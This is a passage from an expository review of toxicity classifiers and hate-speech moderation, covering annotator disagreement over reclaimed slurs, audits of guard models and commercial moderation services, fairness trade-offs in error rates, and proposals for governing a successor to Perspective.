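| Is the slur reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Researchers usually want an alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, of about 0.8. Here all the annotators agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed in only 11% to 13% of posts. Two people gave opposite labels to a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In other posts, the f-word meant a cigarette or the b-word meant a dog.

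Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group doesn't make people agree about its slurs. Their method probably increased the disagreement, since they asked for personal opinions and gave no training, but they set out to measure those differences in opinion.

Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word were closer to the annotators' judgments of outsiders than to their judgments of Black authors. The scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.14 on average if the author was an outsider, and by 0.42 if the author was Black. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' judgments of women, with an average difference of 0.18 for women and 0.22 for outsiders.

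### Comparing the systems with the majority

Chance and Chang tested the four moderation systems, Perspective and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) against the majority's answers to the first question. They asked the general models whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Most of the moderation systems can't answer that question, so a harm flag from Llama Guard, WildGuard or ShieldGemma counted as "derogatory".

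They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels and uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa. The majority considered 59% of the slurs reclaimed. If a system also labels 59% reclaimed, the two would agree by chance on:

0.59² + 0.41² ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0.30, the highest Chance and Chang found across all three slurs, would then mean that the system and the majority agree on about 66% of the posts. The lowest kappa was −0.10. Answering "reclaimed" every time would be right for 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint beat that, and only with a more detailed prompt.

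WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur and nearly every derogatory one, so a forum couldn't use it to moderate posts like these. The result doesn't show that it fails at its intended job, judging requests to chatbots, because these posts weren't requests. Llama Guard often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word, nearly always as hate, although a friendly use doesn't fit its definition of hate.

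### What happened when the policy changed

Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for identifying reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement of any system. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The overall figures suggest that the exception helped ShieldGemma distinguish the two uses a little, but the results for individual slurs don't support this. For the n-word, the probability fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory uses. Mostly, the exception made ShieldGemma more lenient. Leniency alone can produce a high F1 on this dataset, because most of the slurs are reclaimed. A system that never flagged anything would find all the reclaimed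 slurs and be right 59% of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

That is better than ShieldGemma's improved score, yet such a system would be useless for moderation.

The general models received definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. Unlike the original prompt, the new one also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had assumed, so some of the improvement may come from asking the models the same question as the annotators.

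The models reused much of the new prompt's wording in their explanations, whichever label they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from that prompt, became the most characteristic word in their explanations for calling the n-word *derogatory*. A moderator who read such an explanation might think the model had applied the policy carefully, when it may only have repeated the policy's vocabulary.

### How much can the majority label tell us?

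The audit's main weakness is the labels it treats as correct. Annotators agreed on whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed no more than chance would predict, so the majority label for any particular post was close to random. Even a perfect classifier would then have a kappa near zero. No system scored above 0.04 on the n-word. Chance and Chang interpret this as a failure that falls most heavily on Black users, but it could instead reflect the labels. The systems did best on the b-word, which is also the slur annotators agreed on most. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the others would show how well a system could reasonably do.

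WildGuard flagged nearly everything, so its result doesn't depend much on the labels. Llama Guard's high flagging rates for the n-word and the f-word are a better reason for concern than the kappas.

The 300 posts may not resemble ordinary ones, because 141 came from *Learning from the Worst*, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. Flagging a post as harmful may be correct even when the slur is reclaimed, for example if the post also contains a threat. The results for OpenAI's endpoint are hard to interpret, because Chance and Chang describe it as returning scores but also report written explanations from it. They say it shares a base model with GPT-4o, so the two sets of results may not be independent. Apart from GPT-4o and the endpoint, the language models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all of them are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

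### Newer models on simple sentences

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four newer models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

They also handled some of the hardest cases much better than older models. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, while the three small models that Melis and colleagues tested got most such quotations wrong. GLM still had trouble with reclaimed slurs, which appeared in eight of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that it wrongly flagged. It probably got HateCheck's other 11 reclaimed uses of the n-word right, while Perspective had got none right.

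HateCheck repeats many sentences with different groups, so Wang and Song could compare sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Such under-protection is easy to overlook when research concentrates on over-flagging.

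Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women only fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. It doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations cited this omission as a reason. The definition therefore affected Hy4's decisions, but it reduced protection for an omitted group more than it increased protection for a listed one. Anyone writing a policy that lists protected groups should also check how the model treats groups that aren't listed.

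These results probably overstate how well the models would do on real posts, because HateCheck's sentences are simple and the models may have trained on them. The four models, all from Chinese companies, are designed for speed and low cost. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, but a high overall score alone wouldn't show that they treat groups equally.

### Does the model follow the policy?

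A model may also keep applying its own definition of hate speech despite the written policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested this in *Alignment Inertia* with two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They asked each model to keep or remove 500 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, first without a policy and then under two different ones. The lenient policy removes only explicit dehumanisation, while the strict one removes slurs and offensive language regardless of intent.

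| | Removals reversed by the lenient policy | Decisions to keep reversed by the strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral | 73% | 58% |

Barreto and colleagues overstate how often the models resist the policy, because they treat every unchanged decision as resistance. They counted every tweet a model had removed as a conflict with the lenient policy, and every tweet it had kept as a conflict with the strict one. A model that keeps a harmless tweet under the strict policy is following the policy correctly, but the experiment counts this as a failure. The figures show that written policies change many decisions, but they don't measure how often the models fail to follow a policy.

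*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that nine leading models gave a different verdict in between 2% and 9% of cases after trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the prompt. The researchers chose texts that models were likely to be unsure about, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary text. But if the results for borderline posts change slightly after someone edits a policy, the edit may not be the cause.

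A company that controls a model can also change what the model blocks without telling anyone. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly gave OpenAI's and DeepSeek's systems Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. Refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but they sometimes shifted without an announcement. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. Outsiders can't tell whether such a shift comes from a new policy, a separate filter or a retrained model. Developers can avoid this problem by running an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard themselves, because then only they can change the model or the policy.

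## Who should set the definition, and what must be traded off?

Better labels and models would remove many of the errors that toxicity classifiers make, but measures of fairness could still conflict even if every label were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups have different underlying rates of the outcome being predicted, a classifier generally can't treat them equally by every common measure of fairness at once.

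Her example was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants in the data and 39% for white defendants.

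### The arithmetic of unequal error rates

The same conflict arises if toxic comments are more common in one group's writing than in another's. Chouldechova's equation connects four quantities:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-toxic comments the classifier flags, and p is the share of all comments that are toxic. PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR (the false negative rate, or miss rate) is the share of toxic comments the classifier misses. Suppose two groups post 1,000 comments each, and the classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both.

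| | Group A (p = 0.1) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 20 of 900 | 60 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The classifier is nearly four times as likely to flag a harmless comment from group B. A developer could lower the group's false positive rate to 2.2% and keep the precision at 0.8, but the classifier would then catch only about 62 of the group's 300 toxic comments. If those comments mostly attack other members of group B, the group would have fewer harmless comments flagged but less protection from abuse.

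The developer could instead equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If the classifier had the same error rates for group B as for group A, 94% of its flags on group B's comments would be correct, compared with 80% for group A. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, argue against equalising error rates at all. They worked at Facebook, and they start from what each mistake costs. If missing a bullying post is *c* times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove a post when the probability that it is bullying exceeds:

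1 / (1 + c)

If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.91. The formula doesn't contain *p*, so every group should get the same threshold, as long as mistakes are equally bad whoever they affect. Equalising false positive rates would usually mean a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more bullying, which implies that bullying by its members matters less.

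Bakalar and colleagues also object that a false positive rate depends on how many obviously harmless posts people write. If group B posted another 2,000 birthday greetings and the classifier flagged none of them, the group's rate would fall from 8.6% to 2.2%, although 60 people would still have lost a harmless comment. This is a good reason not to judge fairness by that rate alone. The case for equal thresholds is weaker, because a wrongful removal may do more harm to people who have few other places to talk. Bakalar and colleagues accept that a platform may make that judgment, but they want it to do so openly, as a matter of policy.

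### When the base rate is in dispute

So far p has been a fact about the comments. In practice, developers get it by counting annotators' labels, and those may be wrong.

Suppose only 100 of group B's comments are toxic by the written definition, but annotators who misread the group's dialect labelled another 200 toxic. The classifier learns from these labels and flags 80 of the toxic comments, 160 of the mislabelled ones, and the same 60 of the 700 that the annotators labelled harmless. That means it flags 220 of 900 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 24%. Measured against the labels, the rate would still be 8.6%, and the company could blame the gap between the groups on group B's higher rate of toxic comments, even though its own annotators had created most of that rate.

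Chouldechova warns of a similar problem with COMPAS, because the police fail to identify many offenders. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) reanalysed the data, assuming that white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants and that the recorded gap of 12 percentage points came from unrecorded reoffending by white defendants. Under most of the patterns of unrecorded reoffending they considered, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than in the original analysis.

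Toxicity adds a further difficulty because whether friendly swearing is toxic depends on the definition, while whether someone committed a crime is a fact even if nobody finds out. Comparing error rates can't settle which definition to use, because nobody can count errors without one.

Disparate impact measures fairness without using the toxicity labels, by comparing how often each group gets a favourable result. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) uses this measure and gives 0.8 to 1.2 as the acceptable range for the ratio. For example, a classifier that passes 70% of group B's comments and 90% of group A's has a ratio of 0.78, just outside the range. But the measure assumes that the two groups should have similar results, which is the point in dispute. Bakalar and colleagues reject it for moderation because a platform can't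 remove the same share of every group's posts regardless of how much bullying each contains. It is more useful as a warning, since a ratio far outside the range is a good reason to recheck the labels.

### Both errors for the same people

A group can suffer from both over-flagging and missed hate, because different texts cause the two errors, though the equation can make over-flagging look like a necessary result of protecting the group. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed too much implicit hate, which attacks a group without slurs, especially when it concerned LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hatred.

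On ToxiGen, where most of the hatred is implicit, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts with more explicit language, it flagged 42% of the harmless texts and missed 21% of the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ToxiGen texts, because Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one 83% of the time. But if a gay man's affectionate joke scores 0.7 and a polite attack on him scores 0.3, any threshold that allows the joke also allows the attack.

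Sabadin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in eleven languages, using a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, all openly available. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies quoting a hateful remark, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The table gives some of the results.

| System and language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
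|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Keyword list, Hindi | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

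The keyword list tested by Sabadin and colleagues flagged none of the Hindi sentences because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. If they had reported only false positives, the list would have looked perfectly fair to Hindi speakers, even though it offered them no protection.

Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. The evidence on over-flagging is weak, because by their own calculation the differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce. The difference in missed hate is much better supported. Arabic speakers would still face both errors, however PolyGuard performs in other languages. But the sentences are artificial, and all three guard models were designed to judge requests to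 chatbots, so the error rates may not carry over to a real forum.

In the same paper, Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an unknown adult. They expect systems to recognise such behaviour more evenly across languages than vocabulary. This is plausible, but they didn't test it because no suitable test sets exist for grooming, coercion or scams. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops detection systems of this kind, and both co-authors have ties to the company. These interests, which they disclose, are a reason for caution about the proposal. They matter less for the measurements, because others can repeat those with the published code and data.

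### One public standard

If every tool used one published definition, people could compare platforms and models directly, and a company couldn't pick whichever definition made its product look safest. People also don't have to share opinions to apply the same definition. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, annotators given detailed criteria mostly agreed about tweets that divided those who gave their own opinions.

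If everyone uses the same definition, they may all repeat the same mistake. Perspective's definition, which was the nearest thing to a standard, was based on whether a remark makes people leave a discussion. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) points out that this suits a company that wants people to stay but can miss harm. People who face abuse every day may have learned to put up with it, so a remark can hurt them without driving them away.

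If annotators from different groups used the same detailed criteria and still disagreed along group lines, that would be evidence against a single standard. The differences Goyal and colleagues found between their pools of annotators suggest this might happen, but a proper test would need criteria as detailed as those in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

### Letting each platform decide

A cancer support group, a children's game and a forum for drag performers need different rules, and the people who run them usually know their users better than a standards body would. Bakalar and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse: what the product is for, what its rules should be, and whether people and models apply those rules equally. A classifier can apply a bad rule consistently. If the rule bans every use of a slur, it harms people who reclaim the word, and only whoever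 writes the policy can fix that, not the engineers.

In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about image generators. They call the choice of what to filter a "normative governance decision", meaning that it depends on values as well as technical performance.

Platforms also have their own interests. A company may face a scandal if it leaves abuse up, but no consequences if it removes a harmless post. Different definitions also make platforms hard to compare, especially if a company can change its definition overnight by editing a written policy.

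This position would look much weaker if most platforms kept the default definition and threshold of the tools they bought, because then the rules wouldn't be fitted to anybody. Researchers often keep the default threshold, but checking whether platforms do too would require access to settings they rarely publish.

### Asking the people affected

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they studied. Thirty of the papers gave the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

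Answering those questions changes what researchers need to measure. Flagging AAE can spread the idea that the dialect is offensive, remove its speakers' posts and push them to write differently. A false positive rate helps researchers measure the removals, but not the other two harms. Blodgett and colleagues also want affected communities to have power over the technology, including a say in whether anyone should build it.

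The drag queens' tweets that Perspective scored as toxic show that outsiders can miss the purpose of an insult. One of the queens, Darienne Lake, wrote "So proud of this b*tch" about someone appearing on *American Idol*. Díaz and colleagues argue that insults like this strengthen friendships and prepare queer people for real hostility. They compare this to how the ancient Cynics used offence to challenge social conventions and trained themselves to endure hardship. In their view, judging an offensive remark requires knowing whom it is about, that person's position in society, the remark's effect, and its social purpose.

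They don't think consent between speaker and listener is enough, since two homophobic people can happily exchange slurs about gay men. Shared identity isn't enough either, because someone new to drag may take a playful insult for malice, and a stranger who sees it on a public site may be hurt by it. They would allow offensive language where there is a "verifiable absence of harm", but a moderator could rarely verify that.

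Somebody also has to choose who represents a community. Jury learning makes that choice explicit but no easier. Recruiting by identity means collecting sensitive information, and the same few people may have to read abuse about their own community repeatedly.

Chance and colleagues found little agreement within groups about reclaimed slurs, so choosing annotators by identity may not settle the labels. This is strong evidence against treating a group's majority vote as the right answer for each post, but much weaker evidence against letting the group help write the rules. People can disagree about a particular joke and still agree that friendly uses should be allowed.

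### Several scores instead of one

Much of the argument over what counts as toxic arises because the word covers several harms. Suppose missing a threat is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless comment, but wrongly flagging a comment for swearing is nine times as bad as missing one that contains it. By Bakalar and colleagues' formula, the threshold for flagging should be 0.1 for threats and 0.9 for swearing. A classifier that gives only a single toxicity score can't apply both thresholds. Separate scores would also narrow the dispute, since people who disagree about swearing may agree about threats. Hao and colleagues recommend setting a safety target for each harm as well as an overall one.

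The main drawback is the extra labelling and testing, and results from small tests can be misleading. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test has 100 sentences per language, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone. Reliably detecting one language whose error rate is ten points higher takes about 200 sentences per language. For each type of harm, a developer would need that many harmless sentences and that many harmful ones in every language.

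Separate scores are useful only if annotators can tell the harms apart. Founta and colleagues' annotators couldn't distinguish "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". If annotators also couldn't separate threats from insults, even with detailed guidelines, separate scores would add little. People also have to use the scores, and many researchers didn't use the separate ones that Perspective provides.

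### Ten requirements for a successor

In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues propose replacing it with several tools, each for a specific harm, under shared governance. They set ten requirements for these tools, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, with a version others can cite |
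| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Accept information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report on each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, independent of vendors and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, training data and annotation guidelines |
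| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Keep auditing the tool, and publish the findings and the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the tool |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that developers use to call it, so results could shift as Perspective's did. Models that read a written policy have a similar problem, because few people record versions of their prompts.

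Most of the ten requirements would suit any definition of toxicity, so a public standard could govern how developers document and test their tools, while platforms and communities decide what each tool should flag. Scores from different tools would be somewhat harder to compare, but readers could at least see when two scores measured different things.

Some of the requirements conflict with privacy. Using context requires storing information about speakers and their targets, and transparency requires storing personal details about annotators too. A score can also meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a score of 0.4 for the joke about deaf people would meet the uncertainty requirement but not the legitimacy one, because it wouldn't record who disagreed.

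Hartmann and colleagues did not build or test such a tool, or estimate what one would cost. They acknowledge that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and that affected communities should check it. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, offers a precedent for shared governance. Meta started it and transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. Long-term funding is harder to find, because slurs and coded language keep changing, so somebody has to pay for new labels after the first grant runs out.
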